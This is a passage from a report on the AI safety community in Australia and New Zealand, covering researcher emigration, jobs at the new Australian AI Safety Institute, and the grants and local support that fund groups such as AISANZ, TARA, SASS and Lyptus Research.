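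Kidd is the best-documented emigrant. According to the MATS page *Ryan Kidd*, he completed a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland and did independent alignment research for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative before becoming co-executive director of MATS. He also co-founded LISA, the shared office in London. Both organisations now attract other Australians overseas.

Other famous names need more care. Kyriacos's proposal listed three researchers as evidence that Australia produces world-class AI safety talent:

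- Jan Leike of Anthropic is German and came to the Australian National University for his doctorate. Australia helped to train him, but his departure wasn't the loss of someone who grew up there.
- Buck Shlegeris did grow up in Australia. Kyriacos placed him at Anthropic, but he was running Redwood Research.
- Ramana Kumar had already left Google DeepMind, as Kyriacos noted, so that entry records a past job rather than where Kumar settled.

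Zac Broeren, by contrast, moved only from Melbourne to Sydney, to help run TARA and study for a master's degree in AI at the University of New South Wales. Peters and Jack Payne built Lyptus in Sydney instead of joining a group abroad. Chalnev's case suggests that even a MATS place doesn't have to lead to permanent emigration. All of them found or created a local job, which most graduates can't count on doing.

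People who come back are harder to find. Emma Humphrey worked in Britain before organising in Christchurch, but it's unclear whether this was a return to New Zealand. A clearer case, from AI research more generally, is Lucey, who offers himself in *Closer AI industry ties can attract top researchers to Aus* as an example of how to reverse the brain drain. He had left for the United States more than 20 years earlier and later came back to lead an Australian AI institute.

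These cases aren't a representative sample. Successful emigrants have biographies on their employers' websites, and people who stay close to the organisers appear in grant applications. Someone who failed to find AI safety work and went back to ordinary software engineering would probably leave no public trace, whether they had moved to London or stayed in Perth.

### Who is hiring at home?

Lyptus had three people in 2026. Harmony Intelligence and Gradient Institute also have staff in Sydney, but it is unclear how many work on safety. Both contributed to the latest *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. Australia's representative on the report's advisory panel came from Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. Good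 Ancestors, AISANZ and TARA employ a few people for policy work and field-building.

Some people in Australia work for employers overseas. Staff of FAR.AI, which is based in Berkeley, use the shared office in Sydney. A remote job can let people work for a good employer and stay near family, though a 10 am meeting in California falls in the early hours in Sydney for part of the year. A remote job also does less for the local community than a job with a Sydney employer, because the next vacancy could go to someone in any country.

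The most important new employer is the Australian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government announced in November 2025. Most applications for its founding team closed on 18 January 2026. It advertised two senior posts, one to run the institute and one to lead its research and testing, along with jobs for research scientists, engineers and risk specialists. Staff could work from anywhere in Australia but had to be Australian citizens, which excluded foreign graduates of Australian universities and most New Zealanders in Sydney. Many British civil service jobs accept Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in Britain, subject to security checks, so a New Zealander may find it easier to work for the British institute than the Australian one.

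The technical jobs also called for more experience than someone who had just finished a Saturday course would usually have. The less senior research scientist post called for at least three years of empirical research and experience evaluating advanced AI systems, and the equivalent engineering post called for three years of work with such systems. Good Ancestors encouraged people to apply without meeting every requirement and said that work with freely downloadable models could count. The junior risk specialist role was more accessible, since it called for interest or experience in AI safety, security or governance, and less hands-on technical work.

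Only part of the institute does technical research. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of released ministerial briefings, describes four teams. One evaluates AI systems, while the others track emerging risks, advise agencies and manage relations with regulators. The institute is a branch of the department and has no statutory powers. A TARA graduate's coding skills would be most useful in the evaluation team, while a policy graduate might fit any of the other three.

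There is little public information about the institute's hires. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, started as general manager in May. ABC News (2026) reported her appointment from two unnamed sources, and the department then confirmed it. She was also keeping her position leading responsible AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. The department had planned to have in-house testing running by 30 April, before she arrived. In June the industry minister, Tim Ayres, told a Senate committee that the institute was still recruiting. The shared office in Sydney counts institute staff among the people who work there, so the institute had at least one employee in the city by mid-2026, but the government doesn't seem to have published a total staff count.

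The budget gives a rough guide to how large the institute could become. The department received A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that A$3.5 million of the four-year funding was for 2025–26, which leaves about A$8.8 million for each of the next three years. If two-thirds of that annual amount went on staff at A$200,000 each, including overheads, the institute could employ about 29 people. That would be large by local standards, but the staffing share and the cost per person are assumptions.

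| Country | Reported funding for its institute | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| United Kingdom | A$120 million a year | A$120 million |

Dudley-Nicholson gives the British and Canadian figures, and Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) gives Singapore's. Britain has about two and a half times Australia's population, so it spends roughly six times as much per resident.

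The institute's low budget may push people overseas. In late 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about working there. More than half said that funding of less than A$10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The budget is below that in every year announced so far. 90% said the same of an overly bureaucratic culture. People can be stricter in a survey than with a real job offer, and Good Ancestors was campaigning for a stronger institute, but the answers suggest that vacancies alone won't keep the most sought-after researchers.

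Government money can still create jobs outside the institute. Weatherall writes that by July 2026 the institute was working with Gradient Institute on the risks of AI agents interacting with each other, and with CSIRO on alignment. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website. The regulator would enforce legal standards on every company offering the most advanced models in Australia, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It would need staff who can check companies' claims about their models, but it is too early to know how many it will hire or where.

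### Is it a loss when someone leaves?

On one view, training programs should hope that their graduates move to London or San Francisco. The risks from advanced AI are global, and a handful of companies and governments will make most of the decisions about them. A researcher at Anthropic or the British institute can study the newest models, learn from experienced colleagues and perhaps change how a company trains or releases a system. Keeping that person in Melbourne would make everyone slightly less safe, including people in Melbourne. Kidd's career fits this view, because he could hardly have helped hundreds of researchers into the field from Brisbane.

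Lyptus argued for staying in its funding proposal, saying that Australia has the talent but "nowhere near enough institutional capacity" to use it. Without local employers, people who can't move are lost to the field, and those who can move take their experience with them. A few good organisations could change this by training juniors, advising the government and giving emigrants a reason to return. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, federal MP Chaney (2026) proposes A$100 million a year for Australia's AI Safety Institute so that the country could become a world leader in the field.

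Australia may also have influence of its own, and a researcher who moves to California can't advise its government as a public servant. Kyriacos argued that an institute staffed by people who take the risks seriously could use the country's alliance with the United States to promote better global rules. Several respondents to the Good Ancestors survey saw an opening for Australia as a middle power trusted in the Indo-Pacific.

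Lyptus had an interest in its conclusion, since it was asking for money to build that capacity. Part of its argument also supports leaving. It wrote that AI safety non-profits in San Francisco and London are reportedly short of talent, while Australia has too few places to work. If so, an Australian who moves fills a job that might otherwise stay empty, instead of competing with several others for one at home. The argument for staying is much stronger for founders, managers and funders, who can create jobs, than for the average graduate of a Saturday course.

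#### Comparing a local job with one in a hub

Good Ancestors told potential applicants that they would be harder to replace at the Australian institute than in Britain or the United States, where employers have more good candidates. An invented example shows how this could outweigh a hub's advantages. Suppose a job in London does three times as much good as one in Canberra, but the next-best candidate in London would do it 90% as well, compared with 50% in Canberra:

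- London: 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3
- Canberra: 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

On these numbers the person should stay, even though the London job is more valuable. If the next-best London candidate were only 80% as good, moving to London would be better, by 0.6 to 0.5. The two sides can therefore agree about how much hub jobs matter and still disagree about where an Australian should work. Good Ancestors' claim that the local pool is thin is also in tension with Lyptus's claim that Australia has more talent than it can use. Both could be true if the country has many promising juniors but very few people with years of experience.

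#### What comes back

The region loses less from emigration if people return or help from abroad. Kidd, for example, gives advice and talks as well as money. The Global Australians network reports that more than 90% of Australians overseas intend to come home at some point. But they may not follow through, and the network may favour a high figure because it exists to promote ties with expatriates. Anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years would consider a return after 20 years, like Lucey's, too late.

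Good Ancestors tried to bring some people back sooner by scheduling two information sessions about the institute's jobs, one timed for the United States and Asia and the other for Britain and Europe. In a notice, Saleem described the event as especially valuable for people who had been working on AI safety overseas. If some of the institute's technical staff are returned emigrants, that would be good evidence that people with overseas experience can come back once there is a suitable job.

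#### Whether TARA's students could have moved

TARA's format suits people who can't leave their work, studies or families for months. If it mainly attracts such people, most of its graduates will stay whatever the course does, and a high retention rate would be weak evidence of good local opportunities. The case for treating emigration as the goal would also be weaker, because for a parent in Brisbane who can't move, the alternative to a local AI safety job is an ordinary software job there.

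But the pilot also took students, who may be free to move once they graduate. TARA could be a last chance at training for people who can't easily move and a cheap first step towards moving to London for students, so a single retention rate for both groups would be misleading.

### Which records would settle it?

TARA could collect most of what is missing with a few extra questions. At application, it could ask for each person's citizenship and city, and whether they would be able to move abroad within two years. One and three years after the course, it could ask:

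- where they live, and where their employer is based
- whether they turned down a job or fellowship in order to stay, or left because they couldn't find one locally
- what they have done for the region since leaving, such as mentoring, hiring or giving money
- whether they have returned, and what they came back to do.

Asking participants at the start whether they could move abroad matters most. If graduates who could have moved mostly stayed and found useful work, Lyptus's case would look stronger. If they mostly left after failing to find local jobs, having more employers in the region might keep them there, but more training alone would not. If nearly everyone who stayed had been unable to leave, the course would be reaching people that ARENA and MATS miss, and comparing its emigration rate with theirs would make little sense.

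Knowing where people live isn't enough to tell whether they did more good by staying or leaving. Somebody would have to compare what similar people achieved in each place, for example by asking managers in Sydney and London how hard each person would have been to replace. The samples would be small at first. TARA tracked 15 graduates from its pilot, so three of them moving to London would change the retention rate by 20 percentage points. The larger first round of 2026 would be a better place to start. For the pilot, TARA could begin by checking graduates' locations on LinkedIn, which would take an afternoon.

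## Who pays, and what happens when a grant ends?

Local AI safety jobs, courses, meetups and offices last only as long as somebody pays for them. Most of the known money comes from a few American funders, in grants of two months to two years. Local support is mainly fees, free rooms and volunteers' time.

### Known grants since 2024

The table lists money that funders gave or that Manifund's regrantors recommended, and leaves out amounts that were only requested. The sums come mainly from Kidd's Manifund page and from funding applications by Lyptus Research and Sydney AI Safety Space. Two of Coefficient Giving's grants appear in the *Good Ancestors Policy* and *Gradient Institute* entries on Longterm Wiki, a website that copies the funder's grant records. AISTOF is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

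| Date | Recipient | Funder | Funder's country | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024–May 2025 | AISANZ | LTFF | UK and US | Not published | Director's salary |
| October 2024 | Gradient Institute | Coefficient Giving | US | US$20,000 | First Australian AI Safety Forum |
| Late 2024 | TARA | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | US | US$14,901 | Pilot course |
| December 2024 | Good Ancestors | Coefficient Giving | US | US$580,236 over two years | Policy advocacy |
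| Early 2025 | SASH | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | US | US$5,167 | Two months' rent |
| June 2025 | SASS | AISTOF | Not stated | $38,000 | Shared office |
| September 2025 | Sean Peters | Joel Becker, through Manifund | US | US$32,000 | Career change |
| November 2025 | Sean Peters | Joel Becker, through Manifund | US | US$41,000 | Study of AI hacking ability |
| 2025 or 2026 | AISANZ | Coefficient Giving | US | "Over 100K" for 18 months, currency not stated | Salaries and overheads |
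| About April–May 2026 | Lyptus Research | Joel Becker, through Manifund | US | Up to US$100,000, then US$50,000 | Keeping the team together |
| May 2026 | AISANZ | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | US | US$5,000 | Travel to the New Zealand conference |
| June 2026 | SASS | Brayden McLean of Anthropic | US | $10,000 | Shared office |

The published sums, excluding AISANZ's two salary grants, total about US$896,000, assuming SASS's grants were in US dollars and Lyptus received everything Becker recommended. Nearly two-thirds went to Good Ancestors for policy advocacy and a quarter to Lyptus for research. The course, shared offices and conferences received about US$93,000 in total.

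AISANZ hasn't published the exact size of its Coefficient Giving grant. It gave the "over 100K" figure on Manifund in about May 2026, when asked how much it had raised in the previous 12 months, so Coefficient Giving probably made the grant after May 2025. If the 18 months started then or later, the money will run out between late 2026 and late 2027.

TARA's funder for 2026 isn't public either. TARA's 2026 call for applicants offers a free course and lists Kidd as an adviser, but neither it nor Broeren's advertisement for teachers at A$80 an hour names a funder. Kidd's account lists only the 2024 grant to TARA by name. Whoever is paying needs to give much more than Kidd did. At the earlier estimate of A$942 per participant, a round of 75 people would cost about A$71,000 before organisers' pay, nearly four times the cost of the pilot.

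Several larger requests have brought in little or nothing, as far as public records show:

- AISANZ asked for US$121,070 in March 2025 and got nothing through Manifund.
- SASH sought US$31,002 for a full year's rent in early 2025, with no published result.
- Lyptus drew up budgets of US$300,000 and US$600,000 in 2026, and Becker added US$50,000.
- SASS was asking for between US$20,000 and US$86,000 in mid-2026.

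The proposed Christchurch office also had no bids on Manifund.

### AISANZ's funding gap in 2025

In late March 2025, AISANZ had one paid employee, Yanni Kyriacos, and about two months left of the Long-Term Future Fund grant that paid his salary. In an urgent appeal, he asked for enough money to keep AISANZ's existing programs going for another 12 months. Without it, he warned, AISANZ would have to stop full-time work and rely on volunteers.

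The director's salary, US$96,000 or about A$150,000, made up 79% of the request. The other US$25,070 was for marketing and running events, including 20% for unexpected costs. Kyriacos pointed out that the salary was A$10,000 less than he had earned in a corporate job three years earlier. He was the only earner in a family of three, and wrote that a lower salary would put him under considerable pressure to return to the private sector.

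This made a partial grant awkward, because a fifth of the money could have paid for the events but not for the person who organised them. Volunteers could probably have kept the pub meetups going, but would have had more trouble replacing a full-time director's career calls and coordination.

Yanni Kyriacos's Manifund account shows only the grants for TARA and SASH, which total US$20,068. Kyriacos had asked the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, to pay for a year at SASH. Kyriacos, AISANZ's only employee, had therefore made at least five appeals for money in about five months, while also running the network and launching a course.

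AISANZ continued after its earlier grant ended. Michael Kerrison was organising its Melbourne unconference by November 2025, and Coefficient Giving later funded salaries, including one for Emma Humphrey's part-time job in New Zealand. It isn't clear whether AISANZ had any paid staff between the two grants or relied temporarily on volunteers.

The gap may have contributed to Kyriacos's move to TARA and the handover of the shared office to volunteers. AISANZ may also have less to spend than Kyriacos wanted. If Coefficient Giving's grant was only slightly more than US$100,000, it comes to about US$67,000 a year, a little over half the 2025 request.

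### How Lyptus ran out of money

Lyptus Research ran out of money even though its first major study was a success. Becker's second grant was for the hacking study and a project on attack selection. Lyptus Research says the attack selection project never became a finished product. The hacking study went over budget, and Sean Peters used some of his own savings to complete it.

After publishing the study in April 2026, Lyptus asked for US$100,000. Half would pay three people for two months, and US$20,000 was back pay for Peters. Most of the rest was for computing, travel, fees and a reserve. Lyptus wanted time to plan its research properly and register as a charity before applying for larger grants.

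Becker, who works at METR, recommended funding the request in full and criticised Peters for asking for too little. Becker thought the funding discussion should have started at around US$500,000. Becker said the field was in "a state of extreme triage" and didn't want Lyptus to waste time on repeated applications. Peters replied with the two larger budgets, each meant to last six months.

Becker then recommended another US$50,000, the last of Becker's Manifund budget, and asked other funders to consider Lyptus. The extra money would cover about two more months of pay at the rate in the original request. Becker was willing to support a much larger team, but Lyptus would have to find another funder to pay for it.

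### How regranting works

A regrantor who likes a proposal on Manifund recommends a sum and usually explains why in public. Manifund then approves the grant and sends the money. According to Manifund, payment can arrive less than a week after the recommendation. Regrantors have at least US$100,000 each and typically give an early project between US$5,000 and US$50,000, without needing a committee's agreement.

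The grant to SASH shows why speed can matter. The University of Sydney's Knowledge Hub had a room available from March 2025, but Kyriacos didn't expect a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund until 31 March or from the Future of Life Institute until the end of April. Kidd's grant of US$5,167, a sixth of the annual price, was enough to hold the room for March and April. Kidd noted that the office would soon need a larger funder.

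Regranting is fast only after a regrantor has noticed a proposal and decided to support it. The travel money for the New Zealand conference came too late for several of the people AISANZ had hoped to bring. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave away US$2 million in 2025, and acknowledges that contacts, location and expertise limit what any grantmaker sees. Manifund encourages regrantors to search their own networks for good projects that large funders may have missed. This helps people like Kyriacos, whom Kidd already knew, more than someone in Perth who doesn't know a regrantor.

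Kidd had been to Australian AI safety and effective altruism conferences for five years and believed he knew the local talent better than other funders did. He was also an unpaid adviser to AISANZ, the organisation receiving the money. He disclosed this publicly with both the TARA and SASH grants, along with these other ties:

- He was an Australian citizen with personal and professional links to the local communities.
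- Kyriacos had recently invited him to speak at AISANZ's careers conference, without pay.
- He had spoken at the 2024 Forum and at two earlier EAGx conferences, which paid for his travel and accommodation.

He didn't mention in his list that TARA could train future applicants for MATS, which he helps run. This gives him another reason to like the course, though a minor one, because MATS already has far more applicants than places.

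Disclosure lets other people judge a grant, but it doesn't provide a second opinion. Having a committee review a grant for two months' rent might have cost more in staff time than it saved. Independent review would be more useful for a grant the size of Lyptus's. Becker was funding work that extended METR's method and said colleagues had heavily influenced the assessment. Those colleagues knew the subject well but weren't independent of METR.

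### How overseas is the money?

Kidd's grants are hard to classify as Australian or foreign. He is an Australian who works for an American organisation, and although he decides where the money goes, it comes from Manifund's donors.

Some money that appears local also comes from abroad. AISANZ listed NZ$4,900 of venue and other upfront costs for its New Zealand conference as internal funding, but its largest known source of income was Coefficient Giving. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, has also relied on Coefficient Giving.

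A few funders provide most AI safety funding everywhere. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about US$400 million in 2025, roughly 70% of the total for the funders listed. The share is approximate because the total counts some money twice. Nine of the 12 rows in the grants table above are for funding from Coefficient Giving, Kidd or Becker.

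New funding programs don't always bring in new decision-makers. *Find Funding Fast* describes a newer program for small AI safety grants that recruited three Manifund regrantors, including Kidd, as its first reviewers. An Australian applicant whom Kidd turned down on Manifund could therefore have him as a reviewer again.

### Why a small group needs a charity

Good Ancestors, the fiscal sponsor for SASS, has an "equivalence determination", a formal finding that it is comparable to a US public charity. Without one, an American foundation usually has to supervise how a foreign recipient spends the money, which means a lot of paperwork for a small grant.

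Sponsors usually charge for this. Lyptus set aside 5% of its 2026 request, or US$5,000, for the fee. Registering as an Australian charity would give Lyptus its own legal identity, but it would then have to handle its own accounts and reporting. It would also need a separate endorsement for donations to be tax-deductible in Australia.

SASS also depends on its sponsor, Good Ancestors, staying open. Good Ancestors' two-year funding from Coefficient Giving dates from December 2024, so it should end around now unless the funder has renewed it. There is no sign that Good Ancestors is about to close, but if it did, SASS would need a new sponsor even if it had enough money for rent.

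Legal rules can also affect which projects a funder considers. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF* (2026), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy work had taken a disproportionate amount of time. The manager had gradually started to avoid some grants that would be hard for the fund's parent charity to handle. This could affect the many people entering AI safety in Australia and New Zealand who apply as individuals.

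### When the funder closes

The Long-Term Future Fund has since shut down. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs people to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund's managers wanted to do other work, and they thought a new team should earn its own reputation instead of inheriting theirs.

The old managers will continue to oversee up to three-quarters of the remaining money. They plan to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several funders assess applications together. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds says will make quick, early-stage grants, including for field-building.

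This may benefit groups in the region. Lightcone Commons expected to give US$15–25 million in its first round and hold further rounds about every three months. It accepts applications from individuals and organisations outside the United States and doesn't require American charity status. But a group that had built a relationship with the old fund may have to introduce itself again.

### What people contribute locally

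| Source | Contribution | What is known about its value |
|---|---|---|
| Bellroy and Sydney Knowledge Hub | Free rooms for TARA's pilot | TARA had budgeted about A$5,200 for room hire |
| Sydney Knowledge Hub | Offer to pay half of SASH's running costs and fit out the room | About US$31,000 a year, plus about $100,000 |
| SASS members | Fees | About US$14,000 expected over the year from mid-2026 |
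| New Zealand conference attendees | Tickets | NZ$1,970 from the first 13 attendees |
| Australian industry department | Sponsorship of the 2026 AI Safety Forum | Not published |
| Rātā Foundation, New Zealand | Grants to Nelson AI Sandbox | Several hundred thousand dollars |

The Knowledge Hub's offer would have been worth US$31,000, more than any grant known to have gone to SASH or SASS, assuming AISANZ's quoted price was the other half of the running costs. The offer depended on AISANZ finding its own share, for which Kyriacos had turned to overseas funders. It is unclear how much the Knowledge Hub spent before the office moved.

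Free rooms helped TARA stay under budget, and its organisers expected to find them again. But TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* still names funding as the main constraint on another round. Paying a teacher is a much larger commitment than lending out a company's spare meeting room on Saturdays.

Fees from members should cover a quarter of SASS's expected US$56,000 office bill, although SASS describes the office as free. It had US$33,000 in the bank when it applied for more. Together with the fees, that would pay for about nine months of office space, ignoring events, insurance and the sponsor's charges. To cover the whole bill without grants, 20 members would have to pay an average of US$2,800 a year each instead of US$700. Some engineers could afford that, but it would probably drive away students and people between jobs.

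Local philanthropists who fund AI projects mostly support work other than safety communities and technical training. The Rātā Foundation's grants, mentioned in AISANZ's travel-grant proposal on Manifund, support general AI education. In Australia, Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* describes surveys, podcasts and a May 2026 meeting at Parliament House with ministers and international experts, but doesn't mention any grants to AISANZ, TARA or SASS. It also describes Minderoo's support for a new partnership at Cambridge, in Britain, that works on AI governance. American donors were paying for training in Sydney at the time.

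### Do funders change what the groups do?

Overseas money affects how much the groups can do, since it paid for AISANZ's first full-time director and TARA's pilot. It is harder to show that funders have changed the groups' aims.

The best evidence comes from Lyptus, where a shortage of money seems to have been a bigger constraint than a funder's instructions. When Becker called for more ambitious work, Peters responded with larger budgets, but not with the harder hacking puzzles Becker had first suggested. Peters also wrote that on the smaller of the two budgets, Lyptus would probably choose cheaper studies, because limited money can subtly discourage ambitious work.

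A funder's goals can differ from a group's. Kidd supported TARA and SASH partly because Australians can easily get British and American visas, so they could move to the main hubs. Kyriacos wanted to build a local community and create local jobs. But Kidd also thought Australia should have its own AI safety office and that SASH might help the country set up a government institute. There is no evidence that Kidd asked Kyriacos to send graduates overseas.

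Local funders would have priorities too. Rātā's interest in practical education and Minderoo's in public policy might pull groups away from technical alignment. A group that campaigns for stricter AI laws might hesitate to criticise a government department that sponsors its conference. American funders who specialise in AI safety are more likely to understand why someone would spend 14 Saturdays studying how language models work internally.

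The objection that this funding is fragile has more support. AISANZ and Lyptus faced funding gaps within about a year of each other, and their leaders spent time on appeals they could have spent on events or research. But the main problem was that they relied on one short grant at a time. A one-year grant from an Australian foundation would have left AISANZ in the same position once the grant ended.

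The sums are small enough for funders to fix this if they want to. AISTOF has raised more than US$30 million, and its $38,000 grant to SASS was about 0.1% of that. A two-year grant with a renewal decision six months before it ends would give a director time to find another funder or another job. It would also give the funder less flexibility, since a small group's plans can change a lot in two years, as AISANZ's did.
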